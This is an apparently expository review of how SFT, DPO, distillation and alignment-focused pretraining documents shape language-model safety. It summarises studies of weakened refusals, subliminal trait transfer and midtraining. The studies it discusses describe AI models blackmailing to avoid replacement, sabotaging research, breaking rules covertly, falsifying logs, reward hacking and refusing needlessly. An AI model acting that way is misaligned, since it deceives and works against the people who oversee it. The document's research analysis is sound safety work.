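One of Geng and colleagues' results seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues' 2024 finding that imitating a strong teacher was at least as good as feedback. Geng and colleagues started from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and found that DPO with preferred answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model helped more than SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter one. But Sharma and colleagues' models had gone through little or no SFT beforehand, whereas the Tülu checkpoint had already been trained on answers by people and GPT-4o. Further imitation may therefore have had less to add, as Ettinger and colleagues conjectured for Olmo 3.

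One way to test this explanation would be to apply SFT and DPO separately to a base model and to its fine-tuned version, using the same prompts and teachers. If the explanation is right, SFT should work better on the base model and DPO should work better on the fine-tuned one.

The same approach could show whether the choice of objective affects refusals. Each run would start from the same base model and use the same prompts and preferred answers. The DPO run would also use unsafe or needlessly cautious replies as rejected answers. Adding a stronger model's written reasoning to only one run would spoil the comparison, because the runs would then differ in teacher and amount of text as well as objective.

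## What distilled models lose and what they inherit

Distillation from a stronger teacher can improve a student model's answers, but it can also change the student's behaviour. The student may lose a habit from earlier training, such as refusing dangerous requests. It may also acquire a trait of the teacher's that nobody meant to pass on, sometimes from data that contains no visible sign of it. To show that a habit was lost, a researcher has to test the student before and after distillation. Showing that a trait came from the teacher also requires a second student for comparison, trained in the same way by a teacher without the trait.

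### Where DeepSeek's students started

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 together with six smaller models. It made all six by SFT on the same 804,745 examples, according to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which also lists the checkpoint each one started from.

| Student | Starting checkpoint | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base |
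| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Base |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Base |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Chat |

Only the 70B student started from a model that had already gone through alignment training, so it is the only one for which a comparison with a chat model can show what distillation removed. The other five started from base models, which had not had that training. Researchers often compare these five with the Instruct models that Alibaba and Meta built separately from the same or similar base models. If a student is less safe than the corresponding Instruct model, Alibaba's or Meta's chat training produced a safer model than training on DeepSeek's examples did. That is useful to someone choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that distillation made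 anything less safe.

The mistake appears even in vendor documentation, where NVIDIA's page for the 8B student lists its base model as Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared the 7B student with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That student was trained from a version specialised in mathematics, so its starting point differs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in pretraining as well.

The name "R1-Distill" is also slightly misleading about the teacher. DeepSeek sampled about 600,000 of the students' training examples, mostly mathematics and code, from a checkpoint that had finished only the first of R1's two main RL stages. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and came from the data and methods behind an earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3. The second RL stage rewarded R1 for harmless answers, using a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with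 responses labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek had collected the students' data before that stage, so the six students couldn't have learned from the effects of its safety training.

### Safety before and after distillation

Safety tests of R1 itself gave different results. Researchers at Robust Intelligence, a subsidiary of Cisco, and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts, and R1 complied with all of them. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was about as safe as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and safer when a separate risk control system was running. Tests of the weights alone and tests of DeepSeek's full service can therefore give different results, and both can be correct.

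*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3 and raised the possibility that reasoning training was responsible. But DeepSeek built both models from the same base, V3-Base, rather than adding reasoning training to V3, so this is another comparison between siblings. R1 also had little RL on general conduct, because DeepSeek used its helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps.

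Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested all six students in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. They used multiple-choice questions to measure how well each model recognised risky content. They also asked each model risky questions and recorded how often it refused and how often it gave a harmful answer. They compared each student with an Instruct model, which they called its base model.

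| Student | Recognises risk: Instruct model | Recognises risk: student | Harmful answers: Instruct model | Harmful answers: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% | 54.4% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% | 66.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% | 81.9% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 87.4% | 82.6% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

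Only the last row shows the same model before and after distillation, and its results are mixed. The 70B model became worse at recognising risky content but gave harmful answers half as often. Sampling noise would not easily explain either change. The percentages imply that the distilled model answered 76 fewer of 1,567 multiple-choice questions correctly, and questions about discrimination account for 66 of those. Harmful answers fell from 32 to 16 out of 463. The refusal rate rose from 52.5% to 55.1%, which could be noise.

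The test's language remains a confound. All the questions were about risks in Chinese contexts, and DeepSeek's examples were mainly in Chinese and English. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that the Llama 8B student improved because it learned more Chinese, and the same could have happened to the 70B student. Giving both 70B models the test in English would help separate safety from language skill.

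They also fine-tuned R1 and all six students on about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with written reasoning. Recognition of risky content improved by 10.7 points overall and the refusal rate rose by 18.4, with no significant decline in reasoning. We would expect this improvement whether DeepSeek's examples had contained too little about safety or distillation had erased earlier safety training, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

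A better test would train a base model and its Instruct version on the same R1 answers. Comparing the Instruct model before and after this training would measure the loss, and comparing the two students would show how much of the earlier chat training survived. The materials are public, including the 350,000 R1 reasoning traces that Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* uses to reproduce the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's 7B student. A third run, training the Instruct model on equally long mathematics solutions from another source, would show whether R1's answers do more damage than other training of the same kind.

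### Distillation and factual errors

A model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were fact. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA. They grouped the models by how developers had trained them to reason. The table shows the average change in accuracy for each group.

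| Reasoning training | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT followed by RL | 4 | +1.8 points | +2.8 points |
| Distillation by SFT alone | 5 | −2.6 points | −4.0 points |
| RL alone | 3 | −2.1 points | −18.5 points |

All four models with both stages improved on both tests. Yao and colleagues concluded that the complete sequence reduces hallucination and that either stage alone tends to increase it. They acknowledge that they tested released models rather than training their own. A later review, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), calls such comparisons "pipeline-confounded" because the data, rewards and optimisation all change together.

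The pairs in the first group also use different kinds of reference model. One compares R1 with its sibling V3. Another compares Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning, which measures the benefit of reasoning before answering, not the effect of training. A third uses a chat model as the reference because the developer hadn't released the base model. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with its base model. The distilled group is better matched because the references for the DeepSeek students correspond to their starting checkpoints, although the table mislabels the 70B student's starting checkpoint, a chat model, as a base model.

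The prompts may have disadvantaged the distilled models. Base models need examples to produce answers in the right format, so Yao and colleagues put the same three worked examples in the prompts for the chat and reasoning models too. DeepSeek had found that such examples consistently made R1 perform worse. If the models distilled from R1 share this weakness, part of their lower accuracy comes from the prompt.

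Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination, because it scores an admission of ignorance or an unfinished answer the same as an invented fact. Some of the tested models got stuck repeating the same flawed line of thought. Yao and colleagues found this in 17.8% of the wrong SimpleQA answers from DeepMath-Zero, which was post-trained only with RL, compared with 5.6% of those from GLM-4-Z1-32B. Counting false answers separately from missing ones would show how much of the drop in accuracy was due to hallucination.

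They also argue that the models trained with only one stage partly lost an internal signal of uncertainty. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict which questions the model would answer correctly. But nearly all the reported probe accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a mistake in the table, so this part of the argument needs checking.

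DeepSeek's own checkpoints give better evidence because they share a base model. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3-Base by RL without SFT, scored 30.3% on SimpleQA, while R1, whose training included SFT, scored 30.1%. Leaving out SFT therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate about facts, at least at this size.

Another checkpoint isolates the effect of R1's final RL stage. Before that stage, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the same 800,000 examples it used for the six students, effectively making a much larger distilled model. This model scored 24.9% on SimpleQA, and the final RL stage raised the score to 30.1%. On a Chinese version of the test, the same stage lowered the score from 66.9% to 63.7%.

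Other studies also disagree about the direction. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Li and Ng found in 2025 that RL often increased hallucination even after SFT. It also cites work in which RL made models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. The reward probably explains the conflict. If "I don't know" earns nothing and a lucky guess earns full marks, RL encourages guessing, whatever training stage came before it.

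### Learning refusals from a safe teacher

A student that starts as a chat model can become less safe even when its teacher is safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve three chat models' resistance to harmful requests in many languages. They used low-rank adapters to fine-tune these students on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 such requests in ten languages. They then tested the models on 3,150 other requests and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was unsafe.

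| Model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | – |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B IT | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

Repeated runs with different seeds confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen. Gemma averaged 19.7% unsafe answers, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Llama's increase was not significant, but the model gave fewer safe answers because more of its answers were invalid.

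Simple copying can't explain the result, because it would have moved the students' rates towards the teacher's 3.1%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspect that distillation magnified the teacher's remaining weaknesses, that narrow fine-tuning made the students forget earlier safety training, and that many of the teacher's answers were poor examples of refusal. Another model classified a third of these answers as "boundary" cases, meaning careful, harmless discussions of sensitive subjects rather than plain refusals. A student might learn from them to engage with sensitive requests without learning where the teacher would stop.

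Removing the boundary answers reduced or reversed the damage, and two of the models gave fewer unsafe answers. This supports the explanation based on the data, but the removal also made the training set much smaller. Removing the same number of answers at random would show how much of the improvement came from less training.

Forgetting probably played a part too, since all three students became worse at school mathematics, by 4.6 to 7.8 points. The experiment compared the trained models only with the originals, so it can't show how much damage any fine-tuning of this length would have done. Training a control student on ordinary questions and answers in the same ten languages would measure that.

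### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described how a student can acquire a trait from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main experiment. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls, and it then continues lists of numbers. The researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, this student names owls more often than it did before fine-tuning.

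Researchers have also found the effect with traits unrelated to owls, and with teachers that write computer code or chains of reasoning instead of numbers. The essential control is a student trained on numbers that the same model generated under a neutral system prompt. This student gets the same amount of training on the same kind of data, so any increase relative to it must come from the teacher's trait.

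Blank and colleagues explain the effect with a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They found that the system prompt shifted the teacher's activations mainly along one such direction, and that training on the numbers shifted the student's activations along nearly the same one. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Removing the corresponding shift from a trained student eliminated more than half of its acquired preference.

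The information seems to be concentrated in a few tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), an earlier study found it mainly at "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Excluding these positions from training removed most of the effect.

### Why sharing a base model helps

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally did not pass from teacher to student when the two came from different base models. They also gave a mathematical argument that it should pass when both start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument has four steps.

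1. The teacher and student start with the same weights. Acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ.
2. On a number prompt, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ. Here J is a matrix that records how strongly each output depends on each weight.
3. Training the student to match that output moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ.
4. The component of this movement along the teacher's own change is proportional to

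Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|².

A square can't be negative, so a small step of imitation moves the student closer to the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about, unless the trait has no effect on the output. In that case, the step moves the student neither closer nor further away.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, and acquiring the trait changed them by Δ = (1, −1). On some number prompt, the output depends on the weights with strengths 2 and 1, so acquiring the trait raised the teacher's output by 2 − 1 = 1. To raise its own output, the student changes its weights in proportion to (2, 1). The dot product of (2, 1) with Δ is 2 − 1 = 1, which is positive, so the student moves towards the trait. If a student had different starting weights, its output might depend on them with strengths 1 and 2 instead. It would then raise its output by moving along (1, 2), whose dot product with Δ is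 1 − 2 = −1, so it would move away from the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this more intuitively. The teacher's preference slightly changes the numbers in a way that is almost random but determined by the teacher's weights. A student with the same internal structure can recover the preference from these changes, but nothing in a different model links the two.

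The proof covers small training steps and a student trained on the teacher's exact outputs. Real training takes thousands of steps, often on sampled text, and the proof doesn't establish how strong the effect will be there. It also doesn't rule out transfer between models that start from different weights. Such models may happen to respond in similar ways, or the teacher's text may contain clues that any model can use.

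### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the condition using small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. Some of these models share their initial weights but not their pretraining data or its order, and others share the data but not the initial weights. They trained thousands of students on number sequences, varying the settings, and counted how many became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any of the matched control students.

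| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, the same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, initial weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, data order but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, the same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, initial weights but not pretraining data | 37% | 2.1 points |
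| OLMo, pretraining data but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, neither | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One model from each family | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer occurred more often than chance would explain in every row, so sharing initial weights is not necessary. But using the same finished base model made a very large difference. The last column makes the weaker rows look stronger than they are because it counts only the successful students. With one model from each family, 86% of students failed to exceed at least one control.

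Transfer is strongest when teacher and student start from the same pretrained model, so "shared initialisation" is an imprecise name for the condition. Transfer was much weaker between two Pythia models with the same initial weights but a different order of pretraining data than between two copies of one fully pretrained model. In OLMo, sharing only the initial weights gave no clear advantage over sharing neither the weights nor the data.

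Transfer between different models may occur through the frequency of individual numbers. Tang and colleagues kept the frequencies from the teacher's lists but drew each number independently, which destroyed any pattern in the sequences. Within the same model, the resulting lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Similar tests on instruction-tuned models had removed most of the effect, so these frequencies may matter less in the models people use.

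The results also conflict with those of Blank and colleagues on how the student has to be trained. They found subliminal learning only when they trained low-rank adapters with an adaptive optimiser, which scales each weight's updates separately. Tang and colleagues found it when they updated all the weights with plain gradient descent, after raising the learning rate considerably. But their model had only 160 million parameters, compared with 4 to 8 billion in the other study, so it is unclear which finding applies to large models.

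On-policy distillation also passed on preferences, and in fewer training steps than number lists did, even though the researchers removed any student text that mentioned the animal. Transfer fell sharply when they excluded animal names from the teacher's probabilities. Much of the influence was therefore visible in those probabilities, because the teacher had assigned extra probability to words that never appeared in the text. Developers who use this method can't check what a teacher passes on by reading the training text alone.

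### Weakened refusals in harmless answers

The same route that passes on a harmless preference for owls could also pass on a lack of caution. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) made two chat models less inclined to refuse by altering their internal activations, at five strengths. At each strength, they had each altered model answer harmless prompts from a set of 1,000, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. They also trained a control copy on the unaltered model's answers, and then counted how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with.

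They measured transfer as a ratio,

τ = (S_altered − S_control) / (T_altered − T_normal),

where S is a student's compliance rate and T a teacher's. A value of 0 means that none of the change reached the student, and 1 means that all of it did. At the greatest strength, the Qwen2.5 7B teacher complied with 92% of requests, up from 4%. Its student complied with 60% and the control student with 6%, so τ was 54/88, or 0.61. For Llama 2 7B, the teacher rose from 1% to 97% and the student reached 33%, compared with 2% for its control, which gives 0.32.

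The two models responded differently to milder changes. Llama's student complied with only 5% of the requests when its teacher complied with 45%, but with 25% when the teacher complied with 94%. Qwen's students became less safe more gradually. Ratios at the lowest strength mean little. Qwen's τ was 1.00 there because the altered teacher and its student each complied with one more request than their counterparts.

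The matched control student makes this good evidence that the altered teachers' answers caused the loss of refusals, but it is weaker evidence that the cause was hidden. A teacher less inclined to refuse might add fewer warnings to its answers to ordinary questions, and the student could learn from this visible difference. Konig and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test altering the teachers with the same strength in a random direction. Some of the effect could therefore come from disturbing the teacher in any direction, especially for Llama, which produced garbled text in 19% of its outputs at the greatest strength.

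### Changing the student's family

One way to distinguish hidden transfer from visible content is to train a second student, from another model family, on exactly the same data. In each family, one student learns from the teacher with the trait and another from the same teacher without it, so the experiment needs four students in all.

Suppose the trait appears in 40% of the first student's answers and 10% of its control's (all figures here are invented). If the rates in the second family are 35% and 10%, the teacher's text probably contains something any model can learn from, such as a tone or an opinion. If they are 12% and 10%, the transfer depends mostly on the student and teacher sharing a base model, and reading or filtering the data is unlikely to reveal its source. A developer could then avoid most of the transfer by choosing a teacher with a different base.

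The second result needs a further check, because the other family may be slow to acquire that trait. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals and found that subliminal learning failed for some of them even between copies of the same model. Training the second student on text that openly expresses the trait would show whether it can learn the trait at all. Reversing the roles of the two families would also help, because Tang and colleagues found that some models were effective teachers but poor students.

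Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can miss related traits that a student has inherited. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer among 30 favourite colours and found that a student sometimes moved more towards a related colour than towards the teacher's own. An investigator looking for inherited overcaution should therefore test for related habits, such as adding needless warnings, as well as for refusals.

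Transfer to another model family also doesn't prove that a human reader could find the trait in the data. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through filtered prose, which can convey much more than numbers. So the size of the difference between families is more informative than whether the second family shows any transfer.

DeepSeek's six students have different base models from their teacher, R1, so traits they share with it are more likely to have come from the content of its answers than from a hidden signal. The teacher and students may also have learned a trait from the same source. DeepSeek says that some of the web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the pretraining data for Qwen and Llama could well include similar pages. Testing the students' starting checkpoints for the trait would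 show whether it was there before distillation.

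## Alignment documents added before reinforcement learning

Pretraining text contains much writing about AI, from film plots in which a computer turns on its crew to research on how a model might deceive its developers. A model that has learned from this text how AI systems usually act might act the same way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. If this hypothesis is right, some bad conduct originates in pretraining documents, long before any alignment training, and adding documents about well-behaved AI could reduce it.

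### Adding documents to pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion tokens in midtraining. For one model, they added 5 billion tokens of machine-written documents about misaligned AI to pretraining and 500 million to midtraining. For a second, they added the same amounts of documents about AI that faces similar temptations but behaves well. The third, the baseline, had neither set of documents. The fourth was trained on text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI.

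The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety. In each question, the model chooses between two actions, and the score is how often it picks the misaligned one. In one question, for example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers generated the synthetic documents from the 2,671 questions based on articles, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, and generated none for the 1,503 textbook questions.

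All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, which closely followed the Olmo 3 recipe and included safety examples. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions. The prompts described each base model as an AI and each finished model as an AI assistant.

| Documents added | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
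| None, with most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% |

The aligned documents had a large effect, and much of it survived SFT and DPO. They also lowered the base model's rate on the textbook questions from 40% to 6%, so the model had not simply memorised answers to particular questions. But the textbook questions had the same format and author as the others, and the documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test. Long stories about a well-behaved AI companion were much less effective.

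The evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models misbehave is weaker. Adding misaligned documents throughout training raised the base model's rate by only 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, but the filter flagged 9% of the pretraining text, including ordinary articles about machine learning. The filtered model had therefore seen less about AI behaving badly, but it also knew less about AI in general. The baseline's 45% is also hard to interpret, because a model with no preference between the two actions would score 50%.

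SFT and DPO moved the model trained on misaligned documents throughout from 6 points above the baseline to 14 points below it. The model trained on them only in midtraining was still 6 points above the baseline at the end. Both differences kept their direction under all four system prompts tested. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for later training to target.

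However, the comparison doesn't show that timing was the reason. The first model was trained on eleven times as many tokens about misaligned AI as the second. It also came from a separate pretraining run, whereas the second started from the baseline's pretrained checkpoint. The researchers trained only one model per condition, so seed variation could account for some of the difference. Part of the reversal also came before SFT, when the first model's rate fell sharply early in midtraining even though the share of misaligned documents had not changed.

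Testing only the base models would also have given the wrong answer about when to add aligned documents. Adding them in midtraining alone had the larger effect on the base model (39 points versus 36) but the smaller effect after SFT and DPO (21 points versus 29).

### The same documents before RL

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test that included RL, which Tice and colleagues did not use. OpenAI took a pretrained model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents and another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, about 340 million tokens each. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. They scored similarly on science and programming tests, so differences in their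 behaviour are unlikely to be due to skill.

The documents had less effect on tests that were less like them. On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the copy trained on aligned documents did best and the copy trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. OpenAI writes in its introduction that the effects "tend to disappear" with reasoning training, but some of the effect remained on these questions.

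Seven chat tests had less in common with the documents. They included tests of compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT traffic, and willingness to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The two copies trained on documents did about equally well on five of the seven. The copy trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, while the copy trained on misaligned documents did better on a set of difficult dilemmas about human well-being. On all seven tests, both did at least as well as the copy that wasn't trained on either set of documents.

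The agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task with tools, measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems. No copy consistently did best. The copy trained on aligned documents had the highest scores on tests of collusion and falsifying logs, but the lowest on a test of checking long documents. The three averages did not differ significantly.

On tests other than the multiple-choice questions, RL generally affected scores more than the documents did. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as RL went on, even though the RL tasks were about reasoning rather than conduct.

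### What the opposite documents control for

The copy trained on aligned documents did at least as well as the untreated copy on every chat test. However, the copy trained on misaligned documents shows that most of this gain did not depend on whether the AI in the documents behaved well. Without that comparison, OpenAI could easily have reported a success.

Let A, M and N be the scores after aligned documents, misaligned documents and no documents. The difference A − M measures the effect of the message, because the two sets have the same topic, size and range of styles. What they have in common contributes

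(A + M)/2 − N.

Suppose A is 72, M is 70 and N is 60 (invented figures). The message then makes a difference of 2 points, while training on either kind of document adds 11 points on average.

Those 11 points have several possible explanations. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment make the subject more salient to the model, whatever happens in them, and that this may help it learn good conduct from RL. Any additional 340 million tokens of text might have had the same effect. The documents could also have taught the models to recognise tests of alignment, which would raise their scores without improving their conduct in real use. OpenAI recommends checking for this in future work.

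Training a fourth copy on the same amount of unrelated text would distinguish the first two explanations. If the copy scores U, then U − N is the effect of extra training and (A + M)/2 − U is the effect of the topic.

The two sets of documents also overlap in content, because each document is meant to explain why the AI rejected the alternative and so discusses both good and bad conduct. The misaligned example that OpenAI published is a news feature about researchers studying an AI monitor that kept quiet about a security flaw. It discusses what the case means for future safety design, so a model could learn from it that keeping quiet was a failure. A small value of A − M therefore doesn't prove that descriptions of AI have little influence.

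OpenAI left out safety training because it could have amplified or hidden the effect of the documents. This makes the result easier to interpret but harder to apply to production models, which do have safety training. Tice and colleagues found a reversal after SFT and DPO, which shows that such an interaction is plausible. OpenAI also trained only one model per condition and tried only one kind of document. It acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that adding documents earlier might have had a more lasting effect.

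### A control with unrelated documents

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) included the control that OpenAI's test lacked. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They midtrained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and control models on the same amount of unrelated text. After general instruction tuning, they fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice, so the examples didn't distinguish between the two motives.

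The researchers then tested the models on cases where the motives conflict. GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens of charter documents. After the same amount of profit documents, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents strongly affected which motive the model followed, but the effect was fragile. Replacing just 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive reduced charter-following from 90% to 13% in the charter-trained model, and profit-seeking from 92% to 46% in the profit-trained one.

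In conversation, the first model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking only about its values would not have revealed the change. A similar gap between stated values and actions might explain why OpenAI's documents affected multiple-choice answers but not behaviour in agentic tasks.

In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples openly followed the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. The control model learned those five as well as the model trained on charter documents did, so fine-tuning was enough to teach them without the documents. The documents did help with the other two rules, raising compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of those two rules in the documents with general descriptions.

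The documents had less effect when the model was trained with RL instead of SFT. In another Gemma model, charter documents increased charter-following by 34% relative to the control after SFT on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8% after RL without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, the documents helped moderately before RL and slightly less afterwards. The model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

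These RL results have a weaker control than the others, because the charter model had 190 million tokens of midtraining and the control had only 50 million. Baines and colleagues also changed the order of the stages for this experiment. They midtrained a base model and then added the resulting weight changes to a finished chat model, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary pipeline. Most conditions in the study had only one seed.

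Ordinary instruction tuning can also remove the benefit of earlier documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand documents that associated AI with compassion for animals. The model then scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% when it was trained instead on questions and answers with similar content. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. The initial gap may not be due to the format, because the documents provided about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers.

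### Documents followed by alignment training

Two studies from May 2026 found larger benefits. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two Llama 3.1 8B base models on documents that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences. One set of documents based the preferences on affordability and the other on pro-American values. Both models then received identical SFT on conversations that expressed those preferences. Afterwards, the first model preferred more affordable items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The results are averages over four seeds. As in OpenAI's test, the two sets of documents differed in message, but here the later SFT covered the same subject as the documents.

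Li and colleagues also tested agents that discover they may be replaced and could prevent it by harmful means. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on documents about how an AI should think about its own preservation, then on conversations following the same principles. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5%, and neither kind of training alone came close to this. OpenAI's models had no alignment training after the documents, which may be why the documents had so little effect on their conduct. But with enough SFT on written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them. Li and colleagues therefore warn that the documents' benefit might not last after a lot of reasoning training.

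*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit that did persist through RL. Anthropic trained on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate in its test fell from 65% to 19%. The baseline for the stories skipped the document stage, so that comparison can't separate the effect of their message from the effects of their topic or the extra training. This is a particular problem for blackmail, because OpenAI reports that its models trained on documents scored substantially better on a version of the same scenario, whether the documents were aligned or misaligned.

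Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They believe the model was falling back on expectations about AI from pretraining, probably from science fiction. The result suggests that the effect of safety training depended partly on the name, but it doesn't show where the behaviour came from. Changing the stories in pretraining while keeping the safety training fixed would test the pretraining explanation more directly.

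The disagreement between OpenAI's result and these two studies could come from the documents, the later alignment training or the amount of RL. Researchers could narrow this down by training models on aligned, misaligned or unrelated documents, each with and without safety examples in SFT, and then applying the same RL to all six. If the documents' message mattered only in the models with safety examples, the documents would probably work by changing what the models learn from SFT. That effect could last well beyond SFT, since traits from SFT persist in Google's production Gemini models.

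## Gemini: stopping after supervised fine-tuning, then changing the teacher

Google trains its Gemini models by pretraining, then SFT, then further stages that include RL. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026), a Google DeepMind team tested how much the stages after SFT had changed the behaviour of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the lighter Gemini 3 Flash. The team took checkpoints of both models from the end of pretraining, ran only SFT on them with Gemini's own data, and gave the resulting models the same tests as the production models.

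| Test | What the model did | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| ODCV, a benchmark for agents | Pursued a target while subject to rules | How often it broke the rules |
| Alignment dilemmas, adapted from the auditing tool Petri | Responded to a single prompt that posed a dilemma | How often it chose wrongly, and how often it showed awareness of being in a test |
| Safety | Answered harmful requests, and harmless ones that looked harmful | Unsafe answers and needless refusals |
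| Reward hacking | Made a program faster, as timed by a script it could not edit | How often it cheated |
| User prompts | Answered 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from AI Studio, Google's site for developers | How often its reasoning or answer showed each of several behaviours |

The SFT-only models scored much like the production models throughout, which the team had not expected. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, and it now plans to intervene at SFT.

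### What the close match means

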